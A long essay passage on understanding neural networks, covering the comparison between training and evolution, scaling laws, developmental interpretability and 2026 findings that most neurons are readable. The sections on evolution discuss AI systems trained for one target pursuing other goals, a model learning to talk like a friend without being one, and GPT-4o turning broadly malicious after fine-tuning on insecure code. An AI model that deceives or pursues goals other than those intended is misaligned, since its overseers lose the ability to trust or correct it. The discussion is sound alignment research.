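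r_n = r₀ · 2^(0.01n)

A variant with this 1% advantage would go from one in a million to half the population in about 2,000 generations, or 300 days, if no better variant appeared meanwhile. This calculation follows from the rule of selection and would be the same for any mutation with a 1% advantage, whether it affected citrate, glucose or the cell wall. Selection depends on how many descendants a variant leaves, much as a network's loss depends only on its outputs.

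Blount and colleagues could not identify the earlier mutations that had prepared for the change. When they put many copies of the new arrangement into the ancestor, it grew poorly on citrate, while a later clone from the right lineage grew well, so the rest of the genome made a difference. They suspected a mutation in the gene arcB but repeatedly failed to move it between strains. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues later found important mutations in another gene, gltA, that arose both before and after the bacteria began to use citrate (*Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*). But in 2018, thirty years into the experiment, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear why the ability had taken so long to evolve and had appeared in only one of the twelve populations (*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*).

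Different mutations also produced the same ability to use citrate. Blount and colleagues examined 19 citrate users from the repeated runs. Eight had duplications like the original one, but no two had the same boundaries. Six had a mobile piece of DNA inserted near citT, and another had a large section of its genome reversed. As in the modular addition networks, the conditions made a certain kind of solution likely, but chance determined the details. The populations were more alike in their ordinary growth on glucose. Lenski told the Harvard Gazette that they were adapting to glucose in "similar, though not identical, ways".

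The biologists found out how their bacteria use citrate, and the frozen samples helped a great deal. But even though they had set up the experiment themselves, they also needed genome sequencing and altered strains.

### How AI researchers use the comparison

On television, Geoffrey Hinton compared the learning algorithm that people wrote to the principle of evolution. Anthropic's interpretability researchers have made the comparison part of their method. Lindsey and colleagues used the word "biology" in the title of their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Joshua Batson, who leads the company's work on circuits, explained the title in a lecture at Stanford. He said that interpretability is to networks trained by gradient descent what biology is to living things that evolved. In both cases, a process produces complex objects that people can study. Like Amodei, Batson also described language models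 as grown, not built.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use nearly the same phrase, "grown, not crafted". *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page on their book's website, describes natural selection and gradient descent as optimisers that "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior". Most of the page is about how AIs and evolved species differ, and it recommends using biological analogies with care.

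The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), go further and propose that training a language model is a very fast kind of evolution, mislabelled as learning. They borrow Daniel Dennett's term "Darwinian creatures", for organisms whose abilities come from selection rather than experience. The comparison fits a model in use, since its weights normally stay fixed, but it fits training less well, since the same network changes throughout and no population of rivals competes.

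The comparison can also be a reason to take more interest in training. In Quanta Magazine (2025), Naomi Saphra, another researcher who studies language models, cited the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. She says the same of AI and stochastic gradient descent, which is gradient descent using a small sample of the data at each step. The citrate experiment partly supports her view. A biologist who had only a modern bacterium that uses citrate could have found the duplicated gene, but would not have known that earlier mutations had to come first.

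### Two different claims

People use the comparison with evolution to support two claims, often without distinguishing them. The first is that we have to study the product to learn its mechanisms. Knowing a network's loss isn't enough to know how the network produces its outputs, just as knowing that natural selection shaped an organism isn't enough to know how it survives and reproduces.

The other is about goals. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, but people want many other things, and use contraception to have sex without having children. Similarly, training an AI to score well on some measure may produce an AI that pursues something else. This is related to Scott Alexander's point about levels of optimisation, but adds a warning that the difference between what was selected for and what is pursued may be dangerous.

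The claim about mechanisms can be true of a product that has no goals. Thompson's circuit has none, and it did exactly what he had selected for, yet he could not explain how it worked. The claim about goals could be true of a system whose mechanism people understood completely, so evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the other.

One example is enough to show that such a mismatch in goals is possible. People who worry about AI usually want to say that a mismatch is likely, and the human example is much weaker evidence for that, because it is a single case and its details may not carry over to training. Most of the argument about evolution and AI is over those details.

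### Where training differs from evolution

The most important difference is in what changes. Natural selection changed the human genome, the genome built brains, and the brains then learned from experience. Gradient descent changes the weights of the network itself. Thompson's circuit is useful here because it falls between the two:

| | Human evolution | Thompson's circuit | Training a neural network |
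|---|---|---|---|
| What the process changes | Genomes, which build brains that learn | The settings of the circuit | The weights of the network |
| Where changes come from | Mutation and recombination | Random bit flips and splicing | A calculation of how each weight affects the loss |
| Can people repeat the run? | No | Yes, with different random choices | Yes, with the same or different random choices |

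In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope uses this difference to object to the evolutionary argument for the "sharp left turn", the conjecture that an AI's abilities will suddenly increase beyond what the methods that had kept it safe can handle. Supporters of the conjecture point out that human abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards. They think evolution had built brains that improved much faster than evolution could improve them, and that training might likewise build something inside a network that improves faster than gradient descent can improve it.

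Pope replies that the human jump had a cause peculiar to evolution. Over their lifetimes, the animals in a generation together take many billions of small learning steps. Nearly all of that learning disappears when they die, while selection slightly changes the mix of genes. Once people could teach one another, they could keep what earlier generations had learned, and progress became far faster. Gradient descent never loses learning in this way, because each step starts from the weights that the last step produced. So a network can't make a similar jump by starting to keep learning that was previously lost.

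Pope argues that an AI would repeat the human case for the same reasons only if a developer built an obvious second learning process inside it, with an objective that left out human values. The developer would also have to give this inner process about a billion times more optimising power than the outer one and let it run unsupervised.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, objects to the sceptics' standard of evidence. Mowshowitz argues that hardly any example could count if examples are ruled out once somebody understands their mechanism and finds that it does not apply directly to AI, and he does not see the sceptics apply this rule elsewhere. Pope had imagined a carmaker, EVO-Inc, that used landmines as hubcaps, to argue that we could learn nothing about other carmakers from its accidents. Mowshowitz thought that if such a company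 had come to dominate the market, this would be worth knowing. One reply in the discussion of his response was that two situations can look alike and have completely different causes, in which case we should not draw conclusions about one from the other.

Mowshowitz is right that a difference undermines a comparison only if it bears on the reason for the conclusion. Pope's difference does bear on the sudden jump, because the loss of learning at death is a large part of why human abilities rose so abruptly when teaching began, but it does not rule out a jump for other reasons. Later commentators have asked whether the comparison partly applies again to models that reason at length in writing, since training only shapes the process such a model uses to work through a problem.

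Pope's objection does not affect the claim about mechanisms. Thompson's procedure changed the circuit's settings directly, with no genome that built a brain and no lifetime of learning, and the result was still hard to understand. Gradient descent also directly changed the settings of the network that learned modular addition, and that network was hard to understand too.

Critics also use the genome to attack the claim about goals. They argue that a genome can affect the brain only through its development, yet would have to make it want something abstract, such as more descendants, reliably and in any environment. This may be impossible, so evolution's failure to do it is weak evidence about AI. Gradient descent has an easier task because it can adjust the neural network directly. This is a good objection to treating the human case as a forecast for AI. But gradient descent adjusts goals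 only indirectly, through the weights, and two sets of goals that led to the same outputs throughout training would have the same loss.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference and argue that it makes matters worse. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. They say selection could add only a handful of bits per generation. In their view, our ancestors had to look like good friends before they were clever enough to know when lying was safe, and genes could not encode a complete guide to deception. Genes for real friendship were a simpler way to get the same appearance. Gradient descent, however, can adjust billions of weights for every batch of text, so it can store many separate patterns of conversation, and the simple solution is less necessary. An AI might therefore learn to talk like a friend without becoming one, which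 they compare to predicting what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

The account of friendship is the weak point. Yudkowsky and Soares write that evolutionary biologists are still exploring guesses about how such traits evolved. They also concede in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that gradient descent has some preference for simpler solutions, and some of the fine-tuning experiments suggest that this can matter. For example, after fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o became more malicious in general instead of learning a narrow exception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such broad, simple changes more from genes than from gradient descent. The result makes their contrast less sharp, though it does not show that a model trained to sound kind will be kind.

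Their attempt to predict what language models are like inside has similar limits. The open model Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with about four operations that must run in sequence, so it takes about 500 sequential steps per token. They guess from this limit and the large capacity of gradient descent that models of 2024 were huge collections of fairly shallow patterns. The architecture fixes the number of steps for a single token, although a model can get more steps by writing out its reasoning. They call the rest a "wild guess", and by August 2025 they thought that newer models were less shallow.

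People also dispute whether evolution has an objective at all. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, a forum post, argues that people should not treat fitness as something evolution aims at. In reply, one reader conceded that calling fitness the objective was "somewhat sloppy shorthand" but still considered natural selection a reasonable analogy for AIs with the wrong goals. Developers write down a loss before they train, so training has a clearer target than evolution. This makes it easier to say what would count as a mismatch, but doesn't make one less likely. What we call fitness also makes no difference to questions about mechanisms.

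Gradient descent is also more directed than mutation, which changes genomes at random. In the network with two weights, gradient descent from a given start always reaches the same pair. Trying random changes and keeping the improvements would also produce two weights whose product is about 2, but the weights would differ from run to run. Gradient descent therefore makes training more repeatable and easier to analyse mathematically, but it does not give the separate weights a meaning.

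Trained networks are much easier to inspect and change than organisms. Hillis pointed out that biologists know all of the few hundred nerve cells in the worm *C. elegans* and how they are connected, but still cannot really explain how its nervous system works. Developers can read the strength of every connection in a network and record every signal that passes along it. Blount and colleagues never managed to move arcB between strains, but an interpretability researcher can change any weight in a moment and run the same prompt again. Developers can also repeat a training run with one example removed, which nobody can do with the history of a species.

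This is the strongest objection to the claim about mechanisms, because it challenges the pessimism that people often take from the comparison with evolution. Neural networks may turn out to be far easier to understand than organisms. But developers gain this advantage by examining and altering networks, and knowing the training procedure alone would not provide it. The same tools help researchers study goals in a different way, by letting them test a model in situations its training did not cover. Such tests are better evidence about that model than anything in human prehistory.

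Being able to change how a model is trained can even hide how little people understand about it. Batson recalls image generators that drew people with too many fingers. Newer models draw five, but he says developers fixed the problem without working out why the extra fingers had appeared. He worries that such faults may remain at the edge of a model's abilities, in cases where people can no longer check its work.

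## The case for understanding networks through their training

Developers stopped image generators from drawing extra fingers by changing the training, but they didn't explain what had caused the problem. Some researchers still think people can best understand a network through its training, because the training code is short and clear, unlike the finished network.

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) gives the strongest version of this view. Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Students learn to follow the code in a university course, yet neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew felt able to explain how the trained network distinguishes a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.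 They conclude that, for now, people understand neural networks best through the rules by which the networks develop and learn.

### Three rules for tic-tac-toe

They argue that people have so far found a system meaningful only when they had compressed it into a short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player can be unbeatable by following three rules that anyone can learn in a minute.

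Nobody has found anything similar for Go. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that a plausible game has about 800 moves with 100 options at each, which makes 10¹⁶⁰⁰ possible games. A rule that excludes half of them still leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. People have long tried to distil the game into instruction books, with little success. Lillicrap and Kording think this is because the useful rules have a long tail, so a player who has learned any small number of them would still improve a great deal by learning the rest. A network that plays Go well has to contain that knowledge in some form.

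Lillicrap and Kording expect networks that deal with the everyday world to be even harder to compress. Adults know, for example, that balloons are rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. These facts don't follow from any principle, so a system that knows them has to store them, and people know about roughly 30,000 kinds of object. They also report that engineers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which is still too many for anyone to read.

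With the code, people can rebuild the system, adapt it to a new problem and predict some of the effects of a change, whereas the weights alone are useful only for the task the network already does. Lillicrap and Kording recommend the same approach to the brain. They think neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works. Understanding a network through its code is close to Hobbes's maker's knowledge, restricted to the part that people made.

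This is a good argument for teaching students the training code first, but it doesn't cover the data. Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody can communicate the data in any straightforward sense, since someone could hear every image and label described and still not grasp the whole. They also say that most of the information in a working network comes from the data, so the code is easy to understand partly because it leaves out most of what determines the result.

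The argument from compression is also weaker for parts of a network than for the whole. Nobody can reduce an encyclopaedia to three rules, but it is easy to explain how to find an entry in it. A network might likewise store millions of facts and retrieve them by a method that can be described in a page. The study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku described one such method inside a model that nobody could have compressed as a whole. Lillicrap and Kording do allow that rough models of some brain functions, such as eye movements, can be useful.

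They recommend studying the training because they consider understanding of what a network has learned "massively more shallow" than understanding of the code. They don't argue that knowing how a network was trained amounts to understanding what it learned. Better understanding, they say, would require an intermediate language in which people could write a strong Go player without training one.

The psychologist Tal Yarkoni was less patient with the claim that we do not understand neural networks. In 2016 he called it "mysterian", a word philosophers use for the view that consciousness will always be beyond human understanding. His complaint is fair when people demand a short explanation of every decision a network makes. Perhaps no such explanation exists, and someone who knows the code, the data and the weights already knows all there is to know. But one can't assume this about a particular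 network before studying it. Someone who assumed it about the small network that learned modular addition would have missed that the network uses trigonometry to add.

### Forecasting the loss

People who study training can also estimate how well a large language model will predict text before anyone trains it. They use scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, the amount of training data and the computation used to train it.

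Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", trained more than 400 models at Google's AI company DeepMind and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here L is the average next-token loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. Training takes about 6·N·D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more weights and more data.

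DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens of training data. According to the formula, a model a quarter of that size with more than four times the data should do better for about the same amount of computation:

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
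| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

A model that gave every correct token a probability of about 14% would have a loss of 1.94. DeepMind trained the smaller model, Chinchilla, and it did better than Gopher, as predicted, scoring 67.6% against 60.0% on exam questions in 57 subjects. The largest models used to fit the formula had only about 16 billion weights, so the prediction about Chinchilla was a real forecast. OpenAI later reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

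The constants are less certain than they look. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a chart in the DeepMind paper and fitted the formula again. In their fit, Chinchilla's loss is 1.97, close to the original 1.94, but limited data accounts for only 0.075 of it, less than half the original figure.

Neither fit describes the steps by which a model predicts a word. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so learning to add or to break lines at the right place changes it only slightly, and the formula would be the same whichever method the model used. A model's scores on particular tasks are harder to forecast than its loss. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gives an example of a task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Forecasts from the training objective, like the ones about ciphers,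 can pick out particular tasks, but they don't describe the mechanism either.

Scaling laws describe aggregates, as the gas laws do. Lillicrap and Kording warn against taking the comparison further. They argue that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and bear no trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry the effects of the animal's whole life. The weights of a trained network are like brain cells in this respect. A law about averages can predict the loss well without helping to explain what a particular group of weights does.

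### The history of a run

Developers know the training procedure before a run starts, but the training history is specific to that run and can't be known until the run has taken place. Similarly, Richard Lenski knew from the first day of his evolution experiment what he would feed his bacteria, but his colleagues needed frozen samples from later generations to find out when the bacteria became capable of evolving to use citrate.

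In her 2023 essay "Interpretability Creationism", Naomi Saphra argues that researchers neglect a network's training history. They examine the finished network, find a structure in it and guess its purpose, as if somebody had put it there for its present use. Saphra compares them to the Europeans who once admired small birds for their hospitality to cuckoo chicks. Biologists realized that the cuckoos were tricking these birds into raising their chicks only after considering how cuckoos had evolved.

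Some structures in a trained network are left over from early training, and their role cannot be discovered by examining only the finished network. Networks that classify photographs, for example, usually contain neurons that respond mainly to one class of object, but researchers had found that they could remove many of these neurons from a trained network with little effect. In "The Special Role of Class-Selective Neurons in Early Training", Ranadive and colleagues (2023) followed these neurons through training. The neurons appeared during the first few passes through the data, when removing them did harm, and then mostly faded. Suppressing them early damaged the training, but suppressing them later made little difference to the final accuracy.

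The history was useful because Ranadive and colleagues knew what to measure. In the work on grokking, too, researchers had to find the algorithm in the finished network before they could track how it developed. Timaeus, a research group that works on what it calls developmental interpretability, wants a measure that shows when a network's structure changes even if nobody yet knows what the structure is.

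Its main tool is the local learning coefficient, which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. Take a trained network and consider all the nearby settings of its weights. Let V(ε) be the volume of those settings whose loss is at most ε higher. For small ε, and leaving out a slowly varying factor,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. If λ is large, the volume shrinks quickly as the tolerance ε falls, so the weights have to be set precisely. If λ is small, many changes to the weights do no harm.

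The two-weight network that learned to double its input has a λ of ½. Its loss is (w1·w2 − 2)², which depends only on the product of the weights. The settings with a loss below ε lie in a narrow strip along the curve w1·w2 = 2, whose width is proportional to the square root of ε. If each weight had its own correct value, the good settings would instead form a small patch with an area proportional to ε, and λ would be 1. In simple cases like these, 2λ is the number of quantities that training has to get right, which for this network is one, the product of the weights.

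For larger networks, researchers have to estimate λ. In "The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning", Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated it throughout the training of a small two-layer language model. The estimates divided training into stages that matched changes in what the model could do. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then common longer sequences. After that, it formed attention heads that together carry out a more general method, looking for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting whatever followed it. The estimates showed when something was changing, but the researchers needed other tests to find out what had changed.

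How well the underlying theory works is disputed. The forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the theory's predictions for the coefficient fail even to first order, and gives networks that learn modular addition as one of two examples. It describes these failures as interesting rather than fatal. Researchers can still use the estimated coefficient as a sign that something in a network has changed, which is all the study of the small language model required.

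### Neurons with several meanings

In October 2026 a researcher used the way networks develop during training to challenge one of the main reasons for thinking them unreadable, which concerns their neurons. Each neuron responds to an input with a single number, and early researchers hoped each would represent one concept. But many neurons responded to things that seemed to have nothing in common, which researchers call polysemanticity. The standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, which responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars.

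For several years the leading explanation was superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in *Toy Models of Superposition* using networks small enough to understand completely. When a network has many more concepts to represent than neurons, it can represent each concept with a combination of neurons and let the combinations overlap.

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes two neurons that represent five concepts. The concepts can be pictured as spokes of a wheel, 72° apart, with one neuron measuring horizontal position and the other vertical position. If the first spoke points right, the horizontal neuron reads 1 for the first concept, 0.31 for its two neighbors and −0.81 for the other two. Anyone who watched only this neuron would see it react to all five concepts and probably call it a jumble,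 but the two neurons together identify each concept exactly.

The arrangement fails when two concepts occur at once. If the spoke for "apple" lies between those for "dog" and "heart", then "dog" and "heart" together point exactly at "apple", though more weakly than "apple" alone would. This matters little if the concepts are rare. When each of the five appears independently in 1% of inputs, two or more appear together in only about one input in a thousand.

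If networks work like this, researchers can't understand them by reading single neurons. They therefore trained a second network, often a type called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the first one's activity as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. OpenAI used such a method to produce the 2.1 million features among which it found a "toxic persona". But a later Astral Codex Ten explainer, *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, reports that by 2024 and 2025 different teams had produced different lists for the same model. A feature that seemed to stand for God might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to God.

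Some researchers went back to studying neurons. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that accounting for a given piece of a model's behaviour takes no more neurons than autoencoder features.

### "Already clean"

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, went much further. Cammarata had co-written a 2020 paper that presented the cat-and-car neuron as a textbook example of polysemanticity, and he had helped propose superposition as the explanation. In the essay, he wrote that he and others had misread the evidence. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, which benefits if networks are readable.

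When Cammarata looked at the images again, he decided that the neuron detects V shapes. A cat's pointed face and a car seen from the front at an angle both have one. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model. He revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

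According to Cammarata, most neurons that seem to respond to a jumble of unrelated things can be explained by how they grew during training. He describes a language-model neuron that at first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Each step is reasonable, but someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron responded to two unrelated things. He calls this recursive generalisation and compares it to a branch putting out smaller branches. When he retrained InceptionV1 and followed the least readable neurons he could find, they too had come to respond to things related to what they already detected. This is the kind of explanation Saphra had asked for, because the training history explains a structure that looks arbitrary in the finished network.

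He also blames the old architecture. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. When he changed the architecture but kept the model's size and training data the same, he found that 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. When he trained smaller versions, their neurons covered broader categories, so that one neuron might respond to many kinds of car. Superposition would instead predict neurons that combine unrelated things.

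The essay's best-known figures are about language models. In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, his project could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, even by its most generous measure. He now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a more recent open model, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, which leaves 2–4% that nobody yet understands. (A neuron can respond with positive or negative numbers, and he counts each direction as a separate pole.)

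Random sampling could make the 70% figure wrong by about four percentage points either way, which is trivial compared with the gap between 1.7% and 70%. The bigger uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how weak a response one ignores and on what one counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the essay is good work, points out that the two figures in the rise from 1.7% to 90% are not directly comparable.

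A clever person can find something in common between almost any set of objects. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an admiring essay on Cammarata's work, unintentionally shows how easy this is. It describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, and proposes that Italy makes all of them. Other countries also make them all, and someone else might have found a different link. An explanation made up after the fact needs a test on new cases. The V-shape account passes an informal test, since it covers pool tables as well as cats and cars and correctly leaves out the dobermann.

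IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as calling the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought its definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. People outside the field were more excited than people in it. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon thought it might be "remembered as a major moment in scientific history", while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, mostly thought it was fine.

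### The technical paper

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion promised in the essay, appeared on 10 November. It covers another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron they tested, then checked whether the descriptions could predict anything.

Given a description of a neuron, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. This is a fairly easy test. Random text seldom mentions Colorado, for example, so even a crude description of a Colorado neuron would do well. In a harder test, researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong responses with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. They also used the descriptions to write new text,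 and some of it activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions fit more than the examples people had already seen.

The descriptions work best for strong responses, roughly the top and bottom 3% for each neuron. To show that the others matter little, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of responses each time the model processed text. The loss rose by 2.9%, which they call modest. But the scaling formula also predicts a loss 2.9% higher for Gopher than for Chinchilla, and Gopher scored more than seven points lower on the exam questions. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but it suggests that the responses the descriptions leave out can matter a good deal.

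The paper also makes a weaker claim than the essay's title. It finds that most neurons have one role, or one that far outweighs the others, but acknowledges that some are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, provided further support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two questions that seem unrelated, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something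 related to the fact.

### From neurons to algorithms

Even if nearly every neuron in a model had a clear description, people would still have to work out how the neurons combine. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's worry that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture. It gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with one for socks, might form part of a plan to take over the world. The example is a joke, but the modular addition network had the same problem. Short formulas could replace most of its neurons, but a person could read every formula without realising that the network was adding angles.

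Some quantities may be hard to find in single neurons. *the world inside neural networks*, from Cammarata's own company, Goodfire, describes evidence that models represent days of the week and months of the year as loops, and years in history as smooth curves. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the character count as a similar curve. A list of what each neuron responds to might contain all the information about such a curve, but somebody would still have to notice it. Cammarata replies that understanding compounds, because each neuron people explain narrows down what its neighbours can be doing. That may be true, and a more complete map would show whether it is.

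By the end of 2026, then, people could usefully describe most neurons in some large open models, at least when the neurons respond strongly. This is far more than they could do in 2023, and the claim that the inside of a language model is an unreadable jumble is out of date. But this progress doesn't support the argument that people understand these systems because they built them, since Cammarata and the others learned what the neurons do by examining trained networks, with a great deal of help from AI tools. The history of InceptionV1 also counts against the argument, because engineers made the architectural changes to help deep layers learn better, and the more readable neurons were an accident.

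AI systems may soon do more of the examining. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators reported on 2 November that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had worked out from a small network's weights that it had learned to play the video game Pong. Astra also set another network's weights directly, without training it, so that it could play Go. This is a step towards the Go player written without training that Lillicrap and Kording asked for in 2019, but they wanted a strong player and a language that people could use. The networks were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved, thinks Astra could probably do this only because its training had included people's earlier experiments of this kind.
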